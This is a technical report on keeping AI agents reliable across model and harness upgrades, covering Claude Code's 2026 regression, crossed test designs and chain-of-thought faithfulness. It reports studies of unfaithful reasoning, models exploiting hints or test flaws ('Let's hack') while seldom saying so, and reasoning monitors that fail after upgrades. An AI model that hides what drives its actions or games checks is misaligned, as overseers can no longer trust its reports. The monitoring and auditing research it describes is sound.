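- Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of metadata.
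- Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 used different exception types, which are the labels a program attaches to its errors.
- Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 cited security concerns and returned empty JSON (a standard format for structured data) for a prompt that Haiku 3.5 had answered.
- Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python.

Such changes can break an agent even when the model's answer is sensible. Suppose the refund harness expects `{"amount": 38.00}` and the new model writes `{"data": {"amount": 38.00}, "status": "ok"}`. The amount is right, but the harness finds no "amount" field at the top level. Generated code can cause a similar failure by raising a different type of exception. If the surrounding program catches a `ValueError` and asks the customer to correct the order number, a new function that raises a `TypeError` for the same mistake will crash the program.

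This evidence is thin. Chishti and colleagues entered the prompts by hand through Claude's web interface, which shows no fixed version names, and ran each one three to five times. They give examples instead of failure rates. Some of their comparisons are between a small model and a large one, so they don't show what a routine update would change.

Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists four changes that can break code written for Opus 5. For example, a harness can no longer force the model to call a tool. A request that tries to do so returns an error, which an engineer will notice quickly.

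Other changes produce no error. The default effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons, dropped from high to medium. A team that never set it would compare Opus 5 at high effort with Opus 5.5 at medium, and might blame the new model for the difference. The short remarks the model writes between tool calls moved to a different part of the response, where the text is empty by default, so an application that displays or logs them loses them unless someone changes a setting. In Kang and colleagues' notation, these upgrades alter P as well as M, although nobody has edited the prompt.

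### Contracts and release gates

Chishti and colleagues propose that companies treat a model like any other software component that a supplier can change. In their method, a production contract states measurable requirements for the application. A test suite groups prompts by the kind of harm a failure would cause, so that a gain in one group can't hide a loss in another. A compatibility gate then checks each group's results against the contract and holds the new version for review if any group fails.

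In their coding assistant example, generated database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, JSON output must always be valid, and the security tests must find no violations. A contract for the refund agent might look like this (the thresholds are invented).

| Group | Requirement for the new model | If it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment calls | the harness can read every proposed call | block the upgrade |
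| Pressure from customers | no more forbidden proposals than the old model, with the real persona and memory loaded | block the upgrade |
| Inherited memory | at least as many correct answers about past orders as the old model | rebuild the memory and test again |
| Messages to customers | staff find at least 95% of replies clear | a person reviews the replies |

Chishti and colleagues chose their thresholds by intuition and say setting them well is an open problem. They ran each prompt three to five times, which is far too few for a real gate. Goyal and Ray tested a 20-question check for inherited memory and found its estimates were off by about 10 points on average. They recommend using this check to stop an obviously bad migration, but a full test before approving any migration.

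*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure. When a provider releases a new model version, the company suspends the affected agent, discards the record of normal behaviour it used for monitoring, and builds a new one before the agent returns to service. Discarding the old record makes sense, since the monitor would otherwise compare the new model with the old one's behaviour. Suspending the agent seems unnecessary if the company has pinned the old version and can keep it running during the tests.

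A gate also needs a rollback plan, and rolling back may not restore the old agent exactly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* calls the move from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 "mostly drop-in", but Fable 5.1 can't read the reasoning blocks that 5.2 leaves in a conversation. If the shop returns to 5.1 mid-conversation, the provider's software removes those blocks, the request succeeds, and the older model continues without them. The shop should finish open conversations on the new model or restart them, and test the rollback as well as the upgrade.

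Finally, a gate that runs only when the model's name changes will miss changes behind the same name. In Chishti and colleagues' trial, a database function from Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspect a silent change by the provider, though with so few runs it may have been ordinary variation. Running the same suite weekly on a version that nobody has deliberately changed would help distinguish the two.

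## The Claude Code decline of spring 2026, caused by the software around the model

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become forgetful and less intelligent. On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the harness, the software around the model. According to the postmortem, the API and the systems that run the models worked normally throughout. The account is Anthropic's own, but it is specific enough to show how a harness can make an agent worse while the model stays the same.

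### Three changes, each for different users

| Change | In force | Models affected | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Anthropic restored the high default |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | fix in version 2.1.101 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | removal in version 2.1.116 |

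In the first change, Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the interface seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort scored slightly lower and was much faster on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change inside the product and made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default. Anthropic had measured this lower performance but misjudged how much users would mind it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* therefore isn't quite right when it states that internal tests caught none of the three problems.

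Only the first two changes overlapped, from March 26 to April 7, and none of the three was in force between April 10 and April 16. Each change also affected a different group of users. Someone who kept the default effort setting and often returned to old sessions would have had two faults at once in late March, while someone who had set the effort to high by hand and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until April 16. The complaints therefore had no common symptom or starting date. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the reports from the usual variation in user feedback.

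### How the agent lost its reasons

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so on each turn the model can read why it made its earlier edits and tool calls. The bug came from an attempt to make resumed sessions cheaper:

1. The API keeps a processed prompt in a cache and discards it after a period of inactivity.
2. When a user came back after more than an hour, the API would have to process the whole history anyway. Anthropic decided to drop the old reasoning at that point, which left less text to process.
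3. Claude Code did this by attaching an instruction to its request, telling the API to keep only the most recent block of reasoning.
4. It should have attached the instruction once. Instead, it attached it to every request for the rest of the session.
5. Each new block of reasoning therefore displaced the one before. If the user sent a message while the agent was in the middle of using a tool, that started a new turn, and the agent lost even its reasoning about the work in hand.

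The agent could still see its past actions, but not its reasons for them. Suppose it is repairing the shop's refund code. It opens a rounding function, notices that the monthly accounts depend on it, and decides to leave it alone. A few turns later, the history shows only that the agent opened the file and changed nothing. The model may then open the file again, or change the function after all. Users described this sort of behaviour as forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

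The bug also wasted money by causing cache misses. A cached prompt can be reused only up to the point where the new prompt differs from it, and the bug changed the history on every turn by deleting reasoning. Anthropic believes these misses explain separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast.

### Why the tests missed it

The faulty change passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and it involved the interaction between Claude Code's context management, the API and the model's extended reasoning. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week. One experiment, on message queuing, ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed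 the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested public builds.

The postmortem doesn't go through the tests one by one, but it isn't hard to see how they could pass. A unit test of the clearing step would check that it removes old reasoning, and it did. An end-to-end test typically opens a new session and finishes within minutes. To catch this bug, a test has to move the clock forward and then examine more than one request. In simplified code:

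```python
def test_reasoning_after_a_break():
    session = new_session(clock=fake_clock)
    session.send("Fix the refund rounding.")
    fake_clock.advance(minutes=61)
    first = session.send("Carry on.")
    second = session.send("Now run the tests.")
    assert first.clears_old_reasoning
    assert not second.clears_old_reasoning
```

Without the last line, the faulty version passes.

Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the code from related repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. The postmortem doesn't give the number of attempts or false alarms, so we can't tell how reliably such a review would have stopped the change in March.

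### A worse prompt that arrived with a new model

The length limit was an instruction to the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in its final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic released it with Opus 4.7 on April 16 because that model tends to be wordy. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) reports almost the same limits in a March copy of Claude Code's source, where they applied only to Anthropic's internal builds as an experiment.

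During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt and measured the effect of each with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit. The postmortem doesn't specify the evaluation, the number of runs or whether 3% means percentage points. A drop that small is easy to miss without thousands of runs.

It matters that Anthropic tested both models. A team that changes a model and a prompt on the same day has four possible combinations:

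| | Old prompt | New prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | A | B |
| New model | C | D |

The team normally sees only A, before the release, and D, after it. Suppose the success rate falls from 80% to 77%. There are at least three possible explanations, and each requires a different fix.

| Explanation | A | B | C | D | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The new model is worse | 80 | 80 | 77 | 77 | return to the old model |
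| The new prompt is worse | 80 | 77 | 80 | 77 | undo the prompt change |
| The new prompt harms only the new model | 80 | 80 | 80 | 77 | give the new model its own prompt |

Running B and C shows which explanation is right. The effect of the prompt is B − A on the old model and D − C on the new one. The difference between these effects is the interaction:

I = (D − C) − (B − A)

It is zero in the first two rows and −3 in the third.

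Anthropic published no scores for the four combinations, but a similar drop on both models suggests the case in the second row, where the limit did harm with either model. A stronger new model can hide this kind of damage. If the four scores were 80, 77, 86 and 83, the release would look like a three-point gain, even though the prompt had lowered the score by three points.

Users who stayed on Opus 4.6 after April 16 had moved from A to B. If their results got worse, the new model could not be the cause. A company can run the same check after a release by separating complaints from users who switched models from complaints from those who didn't.

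A team should hold other settings constant in this comparison, including effort, because Claude Code now defaults to extra-high effort for Opus 4.7 and high effort for other models. With equal numbers of runs in each combination, detecting an interaction takes four times as many runs as detecting an average prompt effect of the same size.

Removing one line at a time can also mislead, because it measures each line's effect only while all the others are present. Anthropic writes that the limit did harm "in combination with other prompt changes", so the same sentence might do less damage in another prompt. If two lines each cause the same fault, removing either one alone will appear to change nothing.

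### When a tool changes as well

Adding a new tool to the comparison raises the number of combinations from four to eight. Testing all eight lets a team estimate the effects of the model, the prompt and the tool, and check whether any of these effects depends on the other parts. Starting from the new configuration and restoring one old part at a time takes only four configurations. This is usually enough to find a single cause, but it can miss a fault that two parts cause independently.

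Some of the eight combinations may make no sense. If the shop renames a field in its refund tool from "number" to "order_id" and edits the prompt to match, the new prompt tells the model to fill in a field that the old tool doesn't have. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) had this problem when it compared sets of tools, because each set came with its own instructions and the comparison measured the tools and the wording together. It is more accurate to treat a tool and its instructions as one part and vary the rest of the prompt separately. Each combination should also start in a fresh session, because Anthropic warns that software may need adjustment if it changes tools mid-session.

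### Which records would have exposed each fault

The analysis in the table below is this report's, not Anthropic's. It assumes that the person investigating was outside the team that made each change.

| Fault | Record that would expose it | Records that would not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower default effort | the effort value sent with each request | model name; prompt; the user's own settings, if they never set the effort |
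| Deleted reasoning | the number of reasoning blocks that reached the model on each turn | model name; system prompt; tool calls and results |
| Length limit | the full system prompt, or its version and hash | model name; the user's request; effort value |

The model's name reveals none of the three, but tool calls can reveal a symptom. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 234,760 tool calls from 6,852 Claude Code sessions and found that the agent had shifted from researching the code first to editing it first. The postmortem doesn't confirm every claim in her audit, but it is consistent with the symptoms she found. A log of tool calls could therefore have shown that something was wrong, but not necessarily which change caused it, because lower effort and deleted reasoning might both produce that pattern.

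The reasoning count should come from the API's reply rather than from the conversation the harness saves on disk. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, the API clears reasoning on its own servers before the prompt reaches the model, so the saved conversation could be complete even if the model received a version with most of the reasoning missing. Anthropic's reference page for its Ruby library lists fields in the reply for the number of reasoning turns and input tokens that the API has cleared. In a resumed session, the count of cleared turns should be positive once and then return to zero, so a count that stayed positive on every turn would clearly show the bug.

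Around the same time, Claude Code began hiding the model's reasoning from its display. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, explained that this affected only the interface, not how much the model reasoned. An investigator who counted only the visible reasoning might have wrongly concluded that the model had stopped reasoning.

Outsiders can record some of this. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) installed 1,911 releases of five coding agents, each in a fresh container, redirected their requests to a local server, and captured the first request from 1,886 releases. In Claude Code's latest release, the system prompt made up 13% of the request's characters and the tool definitions 77%, so a hash of the system prompt alone would miss most of the instructions. Release 2.1.69 replaced 18 tool definitions with a single search tool, and the next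 release restored them a day later.

Comparing successive prompt captures would have shown the length limit as soon as it shipped, but would not have caught the reasoning bug, which occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. A capture also doesn't show why the text changed. In the four open-source agents, Paixão and colleagues traced the changes to 496 pull requests and separate commits, and only 48% gave a reason for changing the instructions themselves. Prompts that aren't saved at the time may be impossible to recover. *PhysCodeGym* (2026) tried to explain why Claude Code and Codex behaved differently in its tests, but had to rely on later captures because nobody had kept the full Claude Code prompts from those runs.

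### Prompts and tools fitted to each model

In many coding agents, choosing another model from a menu also changes the harness. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven agents and found several that adapt their instructions or tools to the model:

- Codex has a separate prompt for each generation of OpenAI's models. It downloads these prompts from OpenAI's servers and keeps a bundled copy as a fallback.
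- OpenCode chooses among nine base prompts according to the model's name. It also gives GPT models a tool for applying patches and takes away the editing tools that other models use.
- Hermes tells GPT, Gemini and several other models firmly to use their tools, but never sends this text to Claude. Comments in the code cite failures that its developers saw in particular models.

Developers have good reason to do this, since each model behaves differently, but an ordinary model swap then goes straight from A to D. To run B or C, an engineer has to override the harness and test a combination that nobody ships, such as a GPT model with the editing tools meant for Claude. A poor result might only reflect that mismatch. A company can swap the models as shipped to see what its users will get, and run the forced combinations to help explain the difference.

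Codex's design also lets OpenAI change the prompt from the server without releasing new software, so pinning the program's version doesn't pin the prompt.

### Blaming the model, the harness or the pairing

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, applied the crossed design on a much larger scale. They ran four models in each of four harnesses (OpenCode, Codex CLI, Pi CLI and DeepAgents), with four attempts at every task. They left one model out of two of the six benchmarks because it couldn't process images. On 45 difficult software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, two of the models had these average success rates.

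| | Codex CLI | OpenCode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 36.1% | 32.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 30.6% | 62.8% |

Replacing DeepSeek with MiniMax would lower a Codex CLI user's score by 5.5 points and raise an OpenCode user's by 30.6. The better model depends on the harness, and vice versa.

For larger grids, the study computes an interaction residual for each pairing:

Δ = v(m,h) − v(m) − v(h) + v

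Here v(m,h) is the result for model m in harness h, v(m) is the model's average over all harnesses, v(h) is the harness's average over all models, and v is the overall average. A positive residual means the pairing does better than expected from the model's and harness's averages. In a two-by-two grid, each residual is either I/4 or −I/4, where I is the interaction.

Zhang and colleagues apply this formula to the valid completion rate, the share of attempts that end normally with a result the benchmark can score, whether right or wrong. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 in Codex CLI had a residual of −17.6 points on the software repairs and +14.4 on a benchmark of long-context tasks. The residual averaged +0.1 over all six benchmarks, which looks like no interaction.

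An agent can also complete more of its runs but score lower. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work that lasts several simulated days, Kimi validly completed 100% of its attempts in Codex CLI but scored 12 out of 100, while in OpenCode it completed 88% and scored 70. A company that monitored only crashes and unfinished runs would have preferred Codex CLI. Such monitoring could also have missed Claude Code's decline in the spring, because the agent kept running and its sessions could end normally.

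The residuals can only partly assign blame. They depend on which other models and harnesses are in the study, and they treat each harness as a whole, so they can't identify a bad prompt line or a faulty tool. An interaction is also a property of the model and harness together, so its residual doesn't show which of them should change. If MiniMax does badly in Codex CLI, its developer could train it to handle that harness, or someone could adapt the harness to the model.

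A second study suggests that large harness effects are the exception. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent, and repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same harness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of these tasks in each harness. The larger effects occurred in particular pairings of model and harness. On a larger set of tasks, Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode, apparently because that harness doesn't continue replies that reach the output limit.

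The two studies agree where they overlap. Both ran Qwen3.6-35B in OpenCode on 45 of the hardest tasks, and it solved 22% in one and 24% in the other. They probably reached different conclusions because the largest gaps in the first study involve models and harnesses that Liu and Han didn't test. A team that measures an interaction therefore needs a repeat run with nothing changed as a control, as in any other comparison.

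### What Anthropic said it would change

The postmortem ends with a list of safeguards:

- More of Anthropic's staff will use the exact public build of Claude Code instead of the version for testing new features.
- The internal code reviewer will improve and will be able to read additional repositories.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations on each model, and Anthropic will keep measuring the effect of individual lines. New tools will make prompt changes easier to review and audit.
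- Changes meant for one model will apply only to that model.
- Any change that could make the agent less capable will get a soak period, more evaluations and a gradual rollout.

The fourth safeguard would have protected users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 from a limit written for Opus 4.7. It would not have protected users of Opus 4.7, for whom the broader evaluations were the relevant check.

During a soak period, a change stays in limited use for a set time before it goes further. A gradual rollout then gives it to a growing share of users. If Anthropic chooses those users at random, it can compare them with everyone else in the same week and separate the effect of the change from the effects of model releases and other events that affect both groups. This comparison would have suited the reasoning bug, since a group of real users would have included many who left sessions idle. Choosing what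 to measure is difficult because nobody scores ordinary coding sessions as right or wrong. Complaints were too noisy in March, but the rate of cache misses in resumed sessions would probably have revealed the bug much sooner.

Gradual rollouts also make faults harder to investigate from outside. During a rollout, two people with the same version of Claude Code can get different behaviour, and if they compare notes, they may conclude that the fault is random. Each session's log therefore needs to list the active experiments.

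## What the records leave out: the model's own reasoning

Counting the reasoning blocks could have exposed the Claude Code bug, because it only mattered whether the text reached the model. Reading the blocks to learn why the model changed a file is much less reliable, because something can influence a model without appearing in its written reasoning.

The same problem affects written plans, which agents often don't follow, and the reasons agents give for tool calls. Both are outputs of the model, like its promises to obey the rules. A log proves that the model wrote them, but not that they caused the action. Researchers call a chain of thought "faithful" if it states the factors that affected the answer, and they have a fairly simple test for this.

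### Planting a hint

The best-known version of the test is in Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researchers ask the question again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours option C.
3. If the model switches to C, they count the hint as having influenced it.
4. They check whether the chain of thought in the second run acknowledges the hint.

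The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. Because adding the hint was the only change the researchers made, they don't have to guess why an answer changed.

According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the Anthropic paper found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of the answers that the hint had changed, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer, so a long and careful explanation was no sign of completeness. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

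### Rates on newer models

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions from two benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA Diamond. The six kinds of hint always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 10,276 of 35,856 hinted runs. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. As a second measure, a program searched for telltale words, and a panel of three models judged the cases where it found none. These are the results for half of the models.

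| Model | Hint acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | According to the word search and panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

Most of these rates are well above those from 2025, but that doesn't show that newer models are more forthcoming. The rate for DeepSeek-R1, which was in both studies, also rose, from 39% to 74.8%. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and the hosted model may have changed.

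The choice of judge strongly affects the measured faithfulness rate. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 answers in three ways and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as acknowledging a hint. A model may write that a professor favours C, then present its own derivation of C as the reason for its choice. A word search counts this as an acknowledgment, but a judge checking whether the answer depended on the hint may not.

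The ranking of hints is more useful for auditing agents. Models acknowledged the hint in 79.4% of cases when it was presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, but in only 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own previous answer. An agent's history contains many of its own earlier answers, and after an upgrade the new model reads the old model's answers in the same place. Pressure to stay consistent with them may therefore be among the influences least likely to appear in reasoning text.

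Young ran each question only once with each hint and once without, so some of the switches in answers may have been ordinary variation. In those cases the hint had no effect for the model to report. But by Claude Sonnet 4's judgement, every model in the study omitted at least a tenth of the influences on its answers, so none gave a complete account.

### Influences that arrive through a tool

In these tests the hint is part of the question, but an agent gets much of its information from tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this matters. The researchers gave 15 open-weight models questions of opinion or judgement, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's own views. The same evidence appeared either in the user's message or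 in a tool result. It was either a plain summary ("explicit") or raw material such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

For the answers that matched the user's preference, the study then counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded this less often when the evidence came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points, and also when they had to infer the preference.

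Some answers would probably have matched the preference anyway, although the researchers excluded cases where the model took a firm position without the evidence. They also wrote the tool calls in advance, so the models did not choose what to look up. The result should still worry anyone who relies on an agent's reasoning, because a note in a customer's record reaches the refund agent in the same way.

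Asking models to be more open did not reliably help. When Gema and colleagues told the models to name the source of each relevant fact and explain how it shaped the answer, the gap between the two routes narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven models where it narrowed, this was mainly because they became less open about evidence in the user's message.

### What customers can read

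A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can save all of the reasoning text, but a company that uses a hosted model can save only what the provider returns.

Anthropic's current documentation states that customers never receive Claude's raw chain of thought. The API returns either a summary of the reasoning or, by default on many models, an empty text field. *Building with extended thinking* lists Claude Mythos Preview among the models that omit the text unless the customer requests a summary. The API also returns the reasoning in encrypted form so that the customer can send it back with the next request. A customer can therefore store a complete run and still be unable to read the encrypted reasoning in it.

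An upgrade can change what the log contains. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return summaries. An auditor who compares the two sets of logs might mistake the provider's summaries for a sign that the newer model reasons less.

A summary can also omit a factor in the full reasoning. Outside researchers who repeat the hint test on a current Claude model therefore can't tell whether the model or the summary left out the hint. Neither 2026 hint study tested Anthropic's, OpenAI's or Google's hosted models, so the older 25% figure for Claude is weak evidence about the models companies use now.

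The agent's final reply is a poor substitute for its reasoning. In cases where a hint influenced a model's answer, Young used a rough keyword count and found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### Tasks that are too hard without written reasoning

Reasoning text can still be useful. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that it gives people an unusual opportunity to catch misbehaviour, and they base this argument on how the models compute. The paper has contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations.

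Nearly all leading language models are Transformers. A Transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. An early layer can use a later layer's result only after the model outputs a token and takes it back as input. A long chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text at some point. Korbak and colleagues add that people can usually understand the text models produce, because models learn from human writing.

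Models also write down reasoning they don't strictly need. Korbak and colleagues cite cases in which models wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, or wrote that they were transferring money because a website had told them to. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to score whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. The reasoning of several leading models scored highly on hard benchmarks.

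This is compatible with the hint experiments. A correct derivation of C contains everything a person needs to reach C, even if the model looked for a derivation only because a professor favoured C.

An auditor can therefore learn more from what the reasoning text contains than from what it lacks. If the refund agent writes "the amount field takes the order number", the shop has a likely cause to investigate. The shop learns little from reasoning that looks normal, especially about an error like the $4,417.00 one. Copying the wrong number into a field takes few steps, so the model can do it without writing anything about it. Working out whether 30 related orders are part of a fraud probably does require written reasoning, so the text should reveal more in that case.

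The set of tasks that require written reasoning may also be shrinking. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gave models a meaningless count from 1 to 100 before they answered. On one task, this raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 45.8% to 57.0% and that of Gemini 3 Flash from 51.0% to 61.7%. The count contained no reasoning about the task, so the improvement must have come from useful computation that no reader can see. This doesn't refute the argument about long chains, since a fixed count can't carry an intermediate result back to the early layers.

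Korbak and colleagues also warn that changes in training or design could make reasoning less revealing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor.

### Changing one input at a checkpoint

With checkpoints, a team can run its own version of the hint experiment on a real decision. An engineer repeats the single-step test from an old checkpoint, but changes one input instead of the model, and measures how often the proposed action changes. This is a counterfactual test, and it does not require the model to explain itself. The effect of the input is

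E = P(action | original input) − P(action | changed input)

Suppose the shop lets its agent refund faulty goods after the 30-day limit. On day 36, a customer writes that her lamp flickers. The agent looks up her record, which shows that she spent $2,140 at the shop last year. It then proposes a refund, citing only the flicker in its reasoning.

The engineer restores the checkpoint from just after the lookup, before the model has written anything about the record. The harness then samples 500 next actions for each version of the input without carrying any out. These counts are invented, and they include the same test on a replacement model the shop is considering.

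| Input | Refunds proposed by the old model | Refunds proposed by the new model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 410 of 500 | 390 of 500 |
| Different phone number | 405 of 500 | 392 of 500 |
| Spending of $40 instead of $2,140 | 265 of 500 | 384 of 500 |
| No mention of the flicker | 60 of 500 | 55 of 500 |

The phone number is a control. It should not matter, and the small differences in that row are what chance would produce.

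The flicker strongly affects both models' decisions, so the old model's stated reason was real. But the old model's refund rate also drops from 82% to 53% when the customer has spent little, a difference of 29 points (95% interval roughly 23 to 35). If the reasoning behind the 410 original refunds mentions the customer's spending only nine times, it is accurate but seriously incomplete. An auditor who read it would not discover that the agent favours customers who spend more.

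The new model behaves almost the same as the old one on the original request, and the difference between 410 and 390 could be chance. But on the low-spending version, it proposes 384 refunds instead of 265. A regression test with only the original request would miss this change. The shop might welcome the change as fairer or object to the cost, but it should know before the upgrade.

The edited input has to be consistent with everything else the model reads. If the engineer restores a later checkpoint, where the model has already written "she is a valued customer", changing the spending figure won't remove the original figure's influence. The provider of a hosted model may also reject the edit. Anthropic does this on some accounts when someone has changed the system prompt, tools or messages that came before a block of reasoning. The engineer can remove the block, but the model then continues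 without it, so the engineer should remove it from the original version too. Otherwise the comparison will measure two changes at once.

With access to the full reasoning text, the engineer can also edit it. Korbak and colleagues suggest doing this to test whether the text affects the result. If the engineer replaces "the lamp is faulty" with "the lamp works" and the agent still proposes the refund, the proposal probably didn't depend on that sentence.

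A counterfactual test shows only how an input affects this decision in this state. It can miss an input's influence when another input is enough to produce the same decision. For example, if the record also contains a "gold customer" label, changing the spending figure alone may not change the decision, even if the model used that figure. The test also doesn't show how the model got from the figure to a refund.

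### A repair or a luckier sample

After a failure, an engineer may change the prompt, rerun the task and see it succeed. The agent might have succeeded without the change, in which case the change only looks like a repair. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in multi-agent systems.

The SymTrace researchers ran 200 web tasks in each of three agent frameworks, all with DeepSeek-V4-Flash at temperature zero. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed, and human annotators marked the step where each failure became visible. Their tool, SymTrace, replays a recorded run up to a chosen step and continues live from there, so a chance difference earlier in the run can't be mistaken for the effect of a repair.

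They compared several ways of repairing the failures.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the whole task again | 3 | 6.90% |
| Ask the agents to reflect on the failed answer, then run the task again | 3 | 4.29% |
| Have a critic comment on the failed answer, then run the task again | 3 | 3.73% |
| Restart from a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Restart from the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
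| Restart from a suspicious step with an instruction about the problem | 1 | 20.15% |

Rerunning the tasks with reflection repaired 23 runs, while rerunning them with no advice repaired 37, so there is no evidence that reflection helped.

Successful runs also often failed when repeated. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. One successful rerun is therefore weak evidence that anything has been fixed.

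A correct answer can also hide the original fault. In one task, the agents had to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago over ten years, but the pages they retrieved did not contain the data. In a plain rerun, the agents gave the accepted answer, 30%, but said they had relied on general historical patterns. The benchmark counted this as a success, although the agents still hadn't obtained the data.

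The targeted restart did much better than the others, and with only one attempt. But it combined a well-chosen step with specific advice, and Luan and colleagues did not test the two separately. They also used only one model. Holding the earlier steps fixed made failures recur more often, but not always. Based on a language model's comparison of the failures, the same failure recurred in 80.78% of restarts from the marked step and 67.97% of full reruns.

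To test whether a new prompt fixes the lamp error, the shop should restart from the same checkpoint many times with each prompt, old and new. At one error in 200 runs, even the old prompt has about a 5% chance of producing no errors in 600 runs.

### Monitors tuned to one model's reasoning

Some companies may want a program to read an agent's reasoning and flag anything suspicious. Such a monitor can stop working properly after a model upgrade, even if the agent's actions stay the same.

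Suppose the refund agent makes 20 improper exceptions a day, and the monitor searches the model's reasoning for the word "exception". The old model uses the word in 18 of these cases. The new model makes just as many improper exceptions but uses the word in only 8. Alarms fall from 18 to 8, which looks like an improvement. If the new model's reasoning arrives as an empty field, alarms fall to zero.

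The accuracy of more capable monitors also depends on the model they read. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna score how far each answer had been tailored to the user. Across models and conditions, it gave a tailored answer a higher score than an untailored one 59% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Training can raise or lower these numbers. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), extra training of gpt-oss-20b raised a monitor's score on questions with planted cues from 0.47 to 0.82, though in a single training run. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways training can have the opposite effect, such as accidentally letting the chain of thought influence the grade. Customers rarely know which of these happened between two versions of a hosted model.

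*Recursive Governance* proposes a monitor that looks for changes in the reasoning as a whole. An embedding model, like the one that searches an agent's memory, turns each chain of thought into a list of numbers. The average over a set of approved runs, g, becomes the baseline. The monitor compares it with the average over recent runs, p:

D = 1 − (g · p) / (‖g‖ ‖p‖)

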